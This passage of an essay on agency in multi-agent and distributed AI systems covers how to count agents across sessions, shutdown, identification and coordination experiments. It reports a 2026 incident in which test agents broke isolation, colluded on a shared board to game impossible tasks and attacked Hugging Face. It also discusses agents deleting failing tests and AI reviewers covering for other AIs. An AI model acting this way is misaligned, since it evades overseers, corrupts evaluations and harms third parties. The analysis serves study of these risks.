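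The nodes' autonomy also depends on the experiment. Lesser and Corkill call them "semi-autonomous", and one purpose of the testbed was to compare networks in which nodes direct themselves with networks in which some nodes direct others. Nodes that direct themselves can reasonably be called agents, even though their designers gave them all the same task.

Nwana is on firmer ground about the modules of ordinary distributed programs, which he says are not agents. Besides their lack of autonomy, he gives three reasons, following the computer scientists Michael Huhns and Munindar Singh:

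- Such modules are rarely "smart", so they are less robust than agents should be and tend to fail abruptly.
- They exchange low-level messages, while agents exchange high-level ones.
- They work at the symbol level, while agents typically work at the knowledge level. These are Allen Newell's terms. At the knowledge level, one explains a system's behaviour by what it knows and what it is trying to achieve. At the symbol level, one explains it by data structures and the operations on them.

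The first reason is the weakest, because agents can also be stupid and fragile, and making a module more robust wouldn't turn it into an agent. The third is the most useful, especially for a language model that runs on several processors.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) explains that GPT-3 produces each token by turning its input into a table of numbers and passing the table through 96 processing blocks in sequence. Suppose an engineer puts 24 blocks on each of four processors. The second processor receives a table from the first, transforms it and passes it to the third. Nobody could sensibly explain what the second processor does by saying what it knows or wants, because only the complete sequence produces an answer. The four processors therefore run one model, and spreading the blocks over eight processors would not create any new agents.

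In a fleet of coding agents, it helps to explain each instance's behaviour separately. One instance may ask another in English to repair a file, and the second may reply that the file is already correct.

### Counting the agents in 1,000 sessions

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the counting problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or 18, because each has its own task and memory.

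Suppose 1,000 sessions run on one set of weights in a day, using 200 processors. In 400 of them, one company's chatbot answers a single question and keeps nothing afterwards. The other 600 belong to another company's coding agent, which works on 50 software projects in 12 sessions each, one after another. Each project has a file of notes, which every session reads when it starts and updates before it ends.

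| What counts as the agent | Number of agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | Every session uses the same weights |
| The instance | 1,000 | Every session has its own record |
| The instance with its scaffold and memory | 50, or 450 if each chat counts | The sessions on one project share their notes |
| The whole deployment | 2 | Two companies offer a service based on the model |

None of these numbers depends on the 200 processors.

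Counting the weights as the agent helps explain what the sessions have in common. If training gave the model a habit of deleting failing tests, that habit may appear in any of the 50 projects. But weights are stored numbers, and they can't sense or do anything until somebody runs them. This view also has odd results when sessions have opposing tasks. If a buyer and a seller both used the same model to negotiate, one agent would be negotiating with itself.

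An instance meets Franklin and Graesser's definition because it senses and acts. In a coding session, for example, it edits a file, runs the tests and receives the result. But the instance ends with the session, so if a repair took 12 sessions, 12 agents would each have done part of it. A user could also copy a session halfway through and give each copy a different instruction. The two agents would have the same past, and there would be no good reason to call either one the original.

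If the agent is **the instance with its scaffold and memory**, the 12 sessions are one agent that worked on the project all day, which is probably how the project's owners would describe it. This view is less convincing if the sessions run at the same time, because one might delete a file that another is editing. It also doesn't settle whether it would still be the same agent if the developer replaced the weights overnight and kept the notes. The new model would continue the old work but might do it quite differently.

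Counting each deployment as one agent helps people find out which company to complain to. But it is a poor account of agency, at least for the chatbot, because no part of the system uses what happened in one of its 400 conversations to decide what to do in another.

For a coding agent, the third view seems closest to what people normally mean by an agent, because it groups together the things that determine how the work continues. It doesn't always give an exact count, and it gives no special reason to count a chat without tools or memory.

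Arbel and colleagues want to count agents by their goals, which they don't think belong reliably to a model, an instance or a thread. A whole cluster of AI systems may share one set of goals, while two instances of one model may have competing goals, partly because goals come from many sources, including training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and accumulated memories. On this view, the session logs alone wouldn't be enough to count the agents in the example. The 50 projects might contain 50 agents, or fewer if some projects shared an aim.

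### The individuality condition

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set a stricter test. They start with a rough description of agency as a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment, and derive three conditions from it. An agent must be an individual, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity according to norms. Most definitions take the first condition for granted by assuming that someone has already separated the agent from its environment.

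Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to make that separation itself. A workplace consisting of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp doesn't do this. We can call these things one system because they are useful to us together, but nothing about them marks them off from the rest of the office. Being physically joined isn't enough either. A clock's parts are joined, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on somebody's interest in measuring time. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, they say that an organism has an identity of its own, while an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it.

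The paper supports the condition with a regress argument. If an agent needed an observer to make it an individual, that observer would also have to be an individual. If each observer in turn needed another, the explanation would never end, so it has to stop at something that defines its own identity.

*Transforming Agency* explains that a bacterium's metabolism produces the cell's components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The bacterium also moves towards sugar, which helps keep this process going.

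All four candidates from the example fail the test:

- Developers produce the weights and keep them on their computers. The weights do nothing to preserve themselves.
- The software that serves the model separates one instance's record from another's.
- An agent with written memory comes closer, because the notes it writes affect how it behaves later. But a developer decided that the notes belong to it, and it would continue to exist if it never wrote any.
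- A deployment resembles the workplace, since contracts and accounts determine what belongs to it.

*Transforming Agency* reaches the same verdict on language models, which depend on people to exist and keep running. It adds that the system itself is hard to identify. It could be the input as it passes through the model, the operations that transform that input, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The paper compares GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act. It accepts that memory and tools make a language model more of a source of its own activity, but still denies that the result is a genuine agent.

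Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system could in principle qualify as an agent. A program that had to earn money for its computing power, repair its own software and restart itself after a failure would at least be helping to keep itself in existence.

The condition is less helpful for counting. A thermostat fails it too, but thermostats are easy to count. Each has one casing, one sensor and one switch, so every reasonable boundary gives the same answer. With a language model, different boundaries give 1, 2, 50 or 1,000 agents. The regress argument doesn't change this. It may show that some individuals must define themselves, but people do, and they can draw boundaries around everything else. The remaining question is which boundary suits a particular purpose.

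### Evaluating an agent and switching it off

An evaluator who treats the weights as the agent might test them once and apply the result to all 1,000 sessions. This is reasonable for a fact about the model, such as whether it has the knowledge to write a certain kind of malicious program. It is less reasonable for behaviour, because the coding agent has tools that the chatbot lacks and each of the 50 projects has different notes. The coding agent could behave badly on a project whose notes include an instruction to ignore failing tests, even if it behaved well on the other 49.

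If that project's agent starts damaging files, ending the session stops one instance, but the next session will read the same notes and may do the same damage. Deleting the notes or withdrawing the agent's permissions for that project would deal with the cause. Withdrawing the weights would stop the damage, but it would also stop 49 other projects and the chatbot. That might still be the right response if the fault came from training, because deleting one project's notes would leave the fault everywhere else.

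Sometimes there are no running agents left to switch off. In Arbel and colleagues' story, for example, the Qwen agents had shut down months before the investigation.

### Identifiers for AI systems

The investigators in the same story find one name in the records. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the proposed connections, but nobody admits to running that AI. The AI supplied the name itself, so it could be false. Even if it is genuine, the build number identifies at most a version of the software, which thousands of people might be using.

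Identifiers for the 1,000 sessions would have similar limits. An identifier for the weights would be the same in every session. A session number would be unique, but it would be no use for dealing with the agent after the session ended. A project number would last longer, though somebody could copy the notes into a 51st project. An investigator would need both the session number and the account that started the session to find a responsible person.

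Arbel and colleagues call this last task thin identification, connecting each action of an AI to a human. They compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. Thick identification means dividing AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that did wrong. They think the law will need both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They cite *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, as a proposal that could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

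One proposed solution is a legal entity called an A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. Investigators could use the certificate to find the owners, which would solve the "thin" problem of identifying the people behind an AI system's actions.

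The proposed solution to the thick problem relies on incentives. An AI managing an A-corp would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that gave control to other AIs would waste their resources and eventually run out. Each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent, however many instances it used.

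The thin half of this proposal, the certificate, looks more practical than the thick half, the incentives. A certificate could work with any AI system, but the incentives require AI managers that have goals lasting longer than a session and can tell which other systems share those goals. Many of the 1,000 sessions in the example would give a manager little to protect, because a chat that answers one question and ends has no future resources.

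### Whether copies make independent mistakes

Redundancy was one of the original reasons for distribution, and its value depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose a scaffold asks three instances whether a change to a program is safe, and follows the majority. Each instance is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong with this probability:

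$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Suppose three instances answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%.

Instances of one model probably make partly independent mistakes. The software picks each token partly at random, and mistakes caused by an unlucky pick should be largely independent, but mistakes that come from training are correlated because every instance has the same weights. Suppose each instance is wrong about 10% of changes. Every instance gets the same 5% of changes wrong, and they err independently on the rest. The majority of three instances is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more instances can't bring this below 5%.

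Lesser and Corkill recognised a related weakness in their testbed. Real modules with similar errors in their knowledge would tend to make similar mistakes, but the simulation generated mistakes statistically, without that correlation. A simulated network could therefore look more reliable than a real one. Their nodes did have an advantage over three instances that read the same file, because they received data from different sensors. When two nodes agreed about a lorry, their agreement was based on evidence from two places.

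Three instances of the same model that approve a change to a program can be counted as three agents, or as one agent that approved it three times because the weights are the same. The second count is a better guide to how far to trust their agreement if the main danger is a mistake learned in training. A model with different weights, or an instance that had run the program instead of only reading it, would probably be a better second reviewer.

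## When do agents need each other, and when does a group count as one agent?

Adding agents doesn't always help, because three copies of a model that all make the same mistake are little better than one. The value of a group depends on its members' goals, what each can do alone, and how they divide the work.

### Shared goals and differing goals

Durfee and Rosenschein explain that agents in distributed problem solving share a goal, so a designer can rely on the benevolence and veracity that Wooldridge and Jennings describe. Benevolence means that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask. Veracity means that an agent never knowingly communicates something false. A designer can't safely assume either property in a multi-agent system in the original, narrower sense, where each agent pursues its own benefit.

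Suppose two delivery vans each have parcels on both sides of a city, and each would drive 50 km to deliver its own. If they swap parcels so that each covers one side, the total falls from 100 km to 60 km. If one firm owns both vans, only the total matters, so a split of 55 km and 5 km is as good as 30 km each. But if the vans belong to rival firms, the firm whose van would drive 55 km will refuse, because that van would drive only 50 km without the deal.

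The rival vans might agree to split the 40 km saving equally, so that each drives 30 km. But one van can then gain by lying. If it claims that its own round would have taken only 40 km, the saving appears to be 30 km, and the same rule gives it 25 km and the honest van 35 km. The roads and parcels are the same in both cases, so whether the designer has to worry about bargaining and lies depends only on the vans' goals.

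### When one agent isn't enough

Encyclopedias usually define a multi-agent system as one whose agents work towards an objective that no single agent could accomplish alone. For example, two robots that can each lift up to 100 kg can lift a 150 kg crate together, but neither can lift it alone.

Whether agents need each other often depends on a deadline. If one coding agent takes 10 minutes to translate a file, it will take 50 hours to translate 300 files. One agent is enough if its owner can wait until next week, but finishing in 10 hours requires at least five.

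Nwana gives a weaker condition, that the group should be able to do more than any of its members. In symbols:

$$V(a_1, \ldots, a_n \text{ together}) > \max_i V(a_i)$$

Here $V$ is the value added, which may stand for speed, reliability, accuracy or some combination of these. Suppose a program has 10 bugs. One agent finds 6 and another finds 5, including 3 that the first also found, so together they find 8. Since 8 is more than 6, the pair meets Nwana's condition, even though each agent was useful alone. This condition is much easier to meet than the popular idea that a group should exceed the sum of its parts, which would require the pair to find more than 6 + 5 = 11 bugs.

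The condition also ignores the resources the second agent uses, unless $V$ accounts for them. The better agent alone might have found 9 bugs if it had searched for twice as long.

### The contract net protocol

Agents that work together need some way to decide who does what. Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) borrowed one from business, where a firm invites tenders for a job. The agent with a task to give away is the manager, and the agents that might take it are potential contractors. For example, if a coding agent translating a large program wants another agent to take over the database module, the coding agent is the manager.

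1. **Announce.** The manager sends the other agents a short description of the task. It also states who is eligible (perhaps only agents with access to a test database), what a bid should contain, and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid.** Each agent that is free and eligible compares this announcement with any others it has received. If the task suits it, it sends a bid, such as "I can finish in 40 minutes and have done two similar modules".
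3. **Award.** When bidding closes, the manager compares the bids and sends the contract to the best bidder.
4. **Report.** The contractor does the work, sends progress reports if the manager wants them, and finally sends the result. The manager may cancel the contract early.

The roles last only as long as the contract. A contractor that finds the module too large can split it and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. The agents don't need a central list of who is busy, because busy agents don't bid. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again. The drawback is the number of messages. Sending an announcement to 50 agents and reading 20 bids makes no sense for a job that takes a few seconds.

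The protocol works best when the agents share a goal. A selfish agent could promise 40 minutes, win the contract and take three hours. Payment rules from economics can remove some reasons to lie. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder gets the job but is paid the second-lowest bid. If the job would cost three agents £4, £6 and £9, and each bids its true cost, the £4 agent wins and is paid £6. Bidding £5 would still bring it £6, and bidding £7 would lose it the job. The £6 agent could win only by bidding under £4, and would then lose money on the work. The auction doesn't make the winner do the work well, so the manager still has to check the result.

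### Communication as a test of agenthood

Agents built by different organisations also need a common language for announcements and bids. KQML, from the early 1990s, was one such agent communication language, and FIPA ACL was a later standard. Both separate what a message is about from what its sender is doing by sending it. For example, the content "the database module is finished" could be part of a report, a question, or a request to finish the module. A KQML message therefore begins with a word for the type of act, such as "tell", "ask" or "achieve". It then names the sender, the receiver and the vocabulary for interpreting the content.

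The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising or warning. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) give the example "a car is coming", which may just convey information or may also be a warning. A listener can usually tell which from the situation, but a program may not be able to.

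In *Software Agents*, Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) define a program as a software agent if and only if it communicates correctly in an agent communication language. The weak notion of agency, by contrast, includes social ability as one of four properties. Genesereth and Ketchpel allowed that agents could be "as simple as subroutines" (quoted in Wooldridge and Jennings), but expected most to be larger.

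Anyone can apply the test from outside, without knowing how the program works or what its goals are. It also suited the aim of getting programs from different makers to work together. But as a general account of agency, it gives odd results. A payroll program would count as an agent once an engineer gave it a KQML interface, while a robot exploring a cave alone would not. Language models have weakened the test further, because a model given a description of a message format can usually write in it, even if the model is only a chatbot with no tools.

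Agents can also work together without a language. Nwana notes that agents can coordinate their actions without cooperating. *Cooperation without Communication*, a 1986 paper that Genesereth himself co-wrote, considers agents that know the payoffs of each combination of actions and can assume that the others are rational. Such agents can sometimes reach a good joint outcome without communicating.

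### Ten agents that cannot talk

In a more recent example, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game without exchanging messages. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

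The game is hard because agents that react in the same way keep missing the target. If ten agents' guesses total 20 below the target and each agent raises its guess by 4, the total ends up 20 above it. If each then lowers its guess by 4, the total is 20 below again. They would hit the target if only five agents changed their guesses, but they can't discuss which five should.

Groups running GPT-4.1 could solve the game, although each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Their success doesn't prove that they coordinated, because making the model's choices more random raised the odds. Some groups may have succeeded because chance made their members behave differently.

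Riedl therefore tested whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than its members do individually. One of the measures is:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If $S$ is positive, the group as a whole carries more information about its next state than the sum of what its members carry individually.

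This can happen in a simpler game. Two agents each choose odd or even numbers, apparently at random, but their total is always odd in some games and always even in others. An observer who knows whether the present total is odd can predict whether the next one will be, which is 1 bit of information. Either agent's number alone gives 0 bits about the next total, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

The measure can also miss coordination. If ten agents always made the same choice, and each choice predicted the next total perfectly, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits, even if they were working closely together. Riedl acknowledges this weakness and also uses other measures.

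The main experiment had 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a job and personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The typical score, corrected for bias, was above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an engineer can't yet use the test to determine whether a particular group is coordinating.

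The instruction to think about others made the clearest difference. Sets of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error only in that condition. Yet the three conditions had similar success rates, and Riedl didn't try to show that a group beats a single agent. The experiment supports the view that agents can adjust to one another without messages, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so makes them more useful.

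### When more language-model agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups directly. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with one model unavailable for two of the sets. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

- independent, in which agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them;
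- centralised, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it;
- decentralised, in which the agents debate with one another;
- hybrid, which has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

This made 260 combinations of model, design and task. Every combination had the same tools and instructions and a similar limit on total steps, so the agents in a group had to share the number of steps a single agent could use alone. The figures below compare each group design's average success rate with the single agent's.

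| Tasks | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Whether the work can be done in parallel explains the extremes. A financial question may need company filings, news and market data, which several agents can look up at the same time. With a centralised group, the average success rate rose from 35% to 63%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A group split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time.

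Groups were unlikely to help once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicted whether a group would help in 94% of the combinations used to check it. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim that it holds everywhere. Their full statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results. The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so one task changed the success rate by 5 percentage points.

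Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, so they don't mean that an independent group fails 17 times as often as a single agent. Measured by how many tasks went wrong, groups had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of single agents. Both measures favour designs in which somebody checks the work.

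The equal budgets make this comparison stricter than Nwana's. Suppose an agent with a quarter of the budget succeeds 30% of the time, four such agents together succeed 45% of the time, and one agent with the whole budget succeeds 50% of the time. The group meets Nwana's condition because it beats its best member, but its owner would do better with one agent using the whole budget. An owner who can give four agents a full budget each may get more from a group than these results suggest.

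Other work finds that language-model agents work together poorly, even in settings that should favor helping. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes Diyi Yang, senior author of the research it describes, as saying that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in an environment where helping had no downside for the helper and the instructions told agents to help. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

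Researchers in distributed problem solving could assume their agents were benevolent, but telling a language model that it shares a goal with others is apparently not enough to make it act as if it does.

### Are these multi-agent systems at all?

La Malfa and colleagues, including Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, argue that many groups of language models lack important features of a multi-agent system. They make four complaints.

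Developers mostly train language models individually to answer users, then make them cooperate through an orchestrator or a script. The environments are usually text-based and designed only for language models, which leaves out robots and ordinary programs. The agents tend to take turns or work in parallel, although real agents should be able to act and receive messages at any time. Researchers often report surprising group behaviour without measuring it.

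La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting at their own times, in a field where one reading list has more than 1,400 papers. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a clear measure of it. Riedl's test, published a few months later, is one attempt to provide such a measure.

The complaint about training also matters in practice. A model trained only to answer users has had little practice at working out what another agent knows, which would help explain why coding agents work together poorly. But an orchestrated group of such models can still be a multi-agent system, just as a payroll department whose manager assigns every task still has several people in it. La Malfa and colleagues discuss the opposing view that orchestrators and natural language are enough for most purposes, and the results of Kim and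 colleagues suggest that they are enough for financial research.

Their criticism is strongest for groups that vote. If a program asks one model the same question five times and takes the majority answer, the five instances never respond to each other, so calling the system "multi-agent" adds little to the description.

### What makes a group an agent

A group of agents may itself be an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) examines when this is true of committees, companies and states. It begins with a general account of agency, illustrated by a small robot that keeps cylinders upright on a table. An agent has representations of how things are, such as which cylinders have fallen over, and motivations that specify how things should be. It can process both and act when the world doesn't match its aims. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group with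 reasonable consistency.

Consistency is surprisingly hard for a group. Suppose three agents review a program, and their rule is to release it only if it is both correct and secure.

| Reviewer | Correct? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's opinions are consistent, but majorities believe that the program is correct, that it is secure, and that it should not be released. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can guarantee complete and consistent group opinions if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike, and accepts any consistent set of individual opinions.

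A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. For example, it might vote only on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third from those results. The group would then release the program, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases as evidence that a group's attitudes aren't simply shorthand for what most of its members think.

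One objection is that nothing here requires a new agent. Anyone who knows the reviewers' votes and the voting rule can work out the result, so the "group's opinion" is just the output of a calculation. Shoham similarly points out that people can describe a light switch as an agent but don't need to.

The objection seems right for three reviewers whose votes are public. It is weaker for a large organisation, because outsiders rarely know what each member thinks and may predict the organisation's behaviour better from its stated aims and past decisions. Under this reading, whether to call a group an agent depends partly on how useful the description is, as it does for thermostats.

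### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents formed a group that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running a cyber skills test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

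Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway, which gave them a reason to combine. METR found that together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, so they met the strict condition for needing one another.

It also had many features that La Malfa and colleagues had found missing from earlier systems. Agents joined at different times, and no developer had given them an orchestrator. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted often passed parts of the work on to others, much as contractors do in a contract net. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage joint work. One message METR reproduces begins with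 "ASK", followed by the names of the recipient and the sender, a layout very close to that of a KQML message.

METR doesn't discuss List and Pettit, but its findings bear on each of their conditions:

- **Representations.** The board held shared beliefs about how the test worked. One was that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't actually implemented this check, so the group acted for days on a belief that was false.
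- **Motivations.** Some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk in order to get information for the "collective". This suggests an aim beyond each agent's own task.
- **Action.** Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on joint projects, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of those active on the board had joined the attack.
- **Consistency.** This has the least support. A veto is a way to settle disagreements, but METR's account of the norms doesn't establish that the group settled them consistently.

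The coordinator's role also outlasted its first holder. The agent that started the board shared its research with a later agent, which became its designated successor. A group that keeps its aims when its members change looks more like a single agent than a crowd does.

A simpler explanation is that many similar agents with similar problems read the same messages and drew the same conclusions. Seven hundred people who run out of a burning theatre all want the same thing, but they aren't a group agent. This explanation accounts for the common aim fairly well, but less well for the assignments and the agents that took risks for others. The group also wasn't just an extension of its coordinator, which sent only about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active.

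The 700 attackers can therefore reasonably be counted as a group agent for a few days. The case is weaker for all 1,200, since some used the board only to get help with their own tasks. The evidence is also limited, because METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and the investigators' records missed a small part of the communication.

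### Risks that belong to groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes dangers from interactions between AI systems, which studying one system at a time may miss. A group can fail in three ways. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or third parties. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high or an AI reviewer covers for the AI it is supposed to check.

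They also identify seven factors that make such failures more likely. The examples here apply them to coding agents and similar systems.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows that a file is faulty and another builds on it |
| Network effects | An error spreads from one agent to all those that rely on its work |
| Selection pressures | Users keep choosing the agents that bargain most aggressively |
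| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents react to each other's sales and prices collapse |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents would both gain from a deal, but neither can rely on the other's promise |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker splits a harmful job into parts that look harmless to each agent |

Some of these problems can also occur with a single agent, which can know something that its user doesn't. Emergent agency and collusion are the clearest examples of problems that only groups can have. The Hugging Face attack was certainly collusion in this sense, and the joint milestones suggest new abilities at the level of the group.

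An evaluation that runs each agent alone can miss both. Before July, a tester might have learned that an agent would try to cheat on an impossible task, but not what it would do after finding a thousand others with the same problem. To learn that, the tester would have to include other agents in the test, and preferably let the agent contact them without suggesting it.

A group may also be harder to stop than its most important member. Other agents on the board could assign work and pass it on, so switching off the coordinator would probably have slowed the joint projects without ending them. Closing the board would have been a better way to break up the group, but each agent would still have had its impossible task, and METR reports that the agents also used other, smaller boards.

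## What changes when an agent can move between computers?

Closing a message board or switching off a server stops an agent only if it can't carry on somewhere else. In the 1990s, researchers built mobile agents that could carry on running on another computer, such as Telescript programs. Today "mobile agent" often means an agent that operates a mobile phone by reading the screen and tapping on it, and such an agent doesn't need to move between computers.

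Moving between computers doesn't make a program an agent. *Understanding Code Mobility* (Fuggetta, Picco and Vigna, 1998) explains that operating systems can transfer a running program to a less busy computer without the program's involvement. Moving the payroll program this way halfway through the month's payments wouldn't make it any more of an agent. A coding agent can also stay on one laptop and still be an agent. This is why Nwana called mobility neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. Fuggetta and colleagues complained that people still assumed mobile agents must be intelligent and intelligent agents must be mobile, because two research communities were using the word "agent" for different things.

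### A migration, step by step

Nwana borrows the example of a traveller who wants to fly from Baltimore to Austin. She wants to leave between 7 and 9.30 and arrive before noon, with at most one connection and no change at Chicago O'Hare. A program on her home computer might have to download details of more than 200 flights to find a suitable one. She could instead send a program of under 2 KB to search the airlines' computers and come back with a schedule. In Telescript, each of its moves would go like this:

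1. The program reaches a "go" instruction and stops running.
2. The Telescript engine, the software that runs such programs on each computer, packs up the program's code, its data (such as the flights found so far) and its execution state. The execution state records which instruction comes next and which procedures are still unfinished.
3. The engine sends the package across the network.
4. The engine at the destination unpacks the program and checks its credentials. The destination may refuse to admit it.
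5. Once inside, the program continues from the instruction after "go".

Some resources a program uses can't move with it, such as a printer, the example Fuggetta and colleagues give. A huge database could move in principle, but its owner would probably prefer to leave it where it is. When the program moves, it must give up such a resource, find a substitute at the destination, or keep using the original remotely.

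### Strong and weak mobility

Telescript has what Fuggetta and colleagues call strong mobility, because a program's execution state moves with its code. With weak mobility, the code moves, perhaps with some initial data, but the program starts over when it arrives.

Suppose a program is comparing prices at five shops. It has visited three and found a best price of £40. With strong mobility, it moves to the fourth shop's computer and runs the next line of its instructions. Weak mobility can give the same result, but the programmer has to make the program save a note before it leaves, such as "three shops visited, best price £40", and write a routine that reads the note on arrival and works out what to do next.

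Aglets, a Java system from the late 1990s, has weak mobility. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) calls it probably the most popular of the Java systems, but describes Telescript, which was about four years older, as more sophisticated than anything that had followed. Unlike Aglets, Telescript had built-in control over the resources a visiting program could use.

Java doesn't support strong mobility, in which a program takes its execution state with it to another computer. Some researchers modified the Java software to allow this, but their agents then couldn't run on ordinary Java systems. Others rewrote each agent so that it saved its own state, which made the agents much larger. A third group said that strong mobility wasn't really necessary. Java supplied most of the other parts, so a basic system was easy to build, and a list kept at the University of Stuttgart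 had 72 of them by 2000. Carzaniga and colleagues calculate that about one new system had appeared each month since 1994, and say that very few added anything new.

### When sending the program saves traffic

The main argument for mobile agents was that they would reduce network traffic. In *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents*, Lange recommended moving the computation to the data rather than the reverse. Lange helped create Aglets and then worked for General Magic, the company behind Telescript, so he had reasons to favor the technology.

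An invented example shows when he would be right. A user wants to search 10,000 records of 2 KB each on a distant computer. Reading every record over the network moves 20 MB. Sending a 50 KB program that searches them there and returns 20 KB of results moves 70 KB, almost 300 times less. But if there are only 10 records, reading them remotely moves 20 KB, less than the program alone. If the results always take up 20 KB, both methods move the same amount of data at 35 records.

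But the program in this example doesn't have to be a mobile agent. It runs in one place and sends back its results, which Carzaniga and colleagues call remote evaluation. Database queries have worked this way for decades. A mobile agent can also carry its state on to the next computer, which can increase the traffic.

Suppose the user has five databases like the first. Sending the program to each one separately moves 5 × 70 = 350 KB. A mobile agent that visits all five and returns makes six trips with its 50 KB of code, which moves 300 KB. It also carries the results it has accumulated: 20 KB when it leaves the first database, 40 KB when it leaves the second, and so on up to 100 KB when it leaves the fifth. These add another 300 KB, for a total of 600 KB. Carzaniga and colleagues had already pointed out in 1997 that an agent's state can grow at each hop.

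They found a better use for mobile agents in network management. To find the busiest connection in a network, an agent needs to carry only the highest figure so far. In the example above, its six trips would still move about 300 KB, compared with 250 KB for sending the program out five times. But only the first and last trips would use the manager's connection, which would carry 100 KB instead of 250 KB. This would help when a fault had already congested that connection.

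Lange had other arguments that don't depend on total traffic. The owner of a portable device with an expensive or unreliable connection could send out an agent, disconnect, and collect it later. An agent on a factory robot could also react faster than a controller at the other end of a slow network.

### Why mobile agents stayed rare

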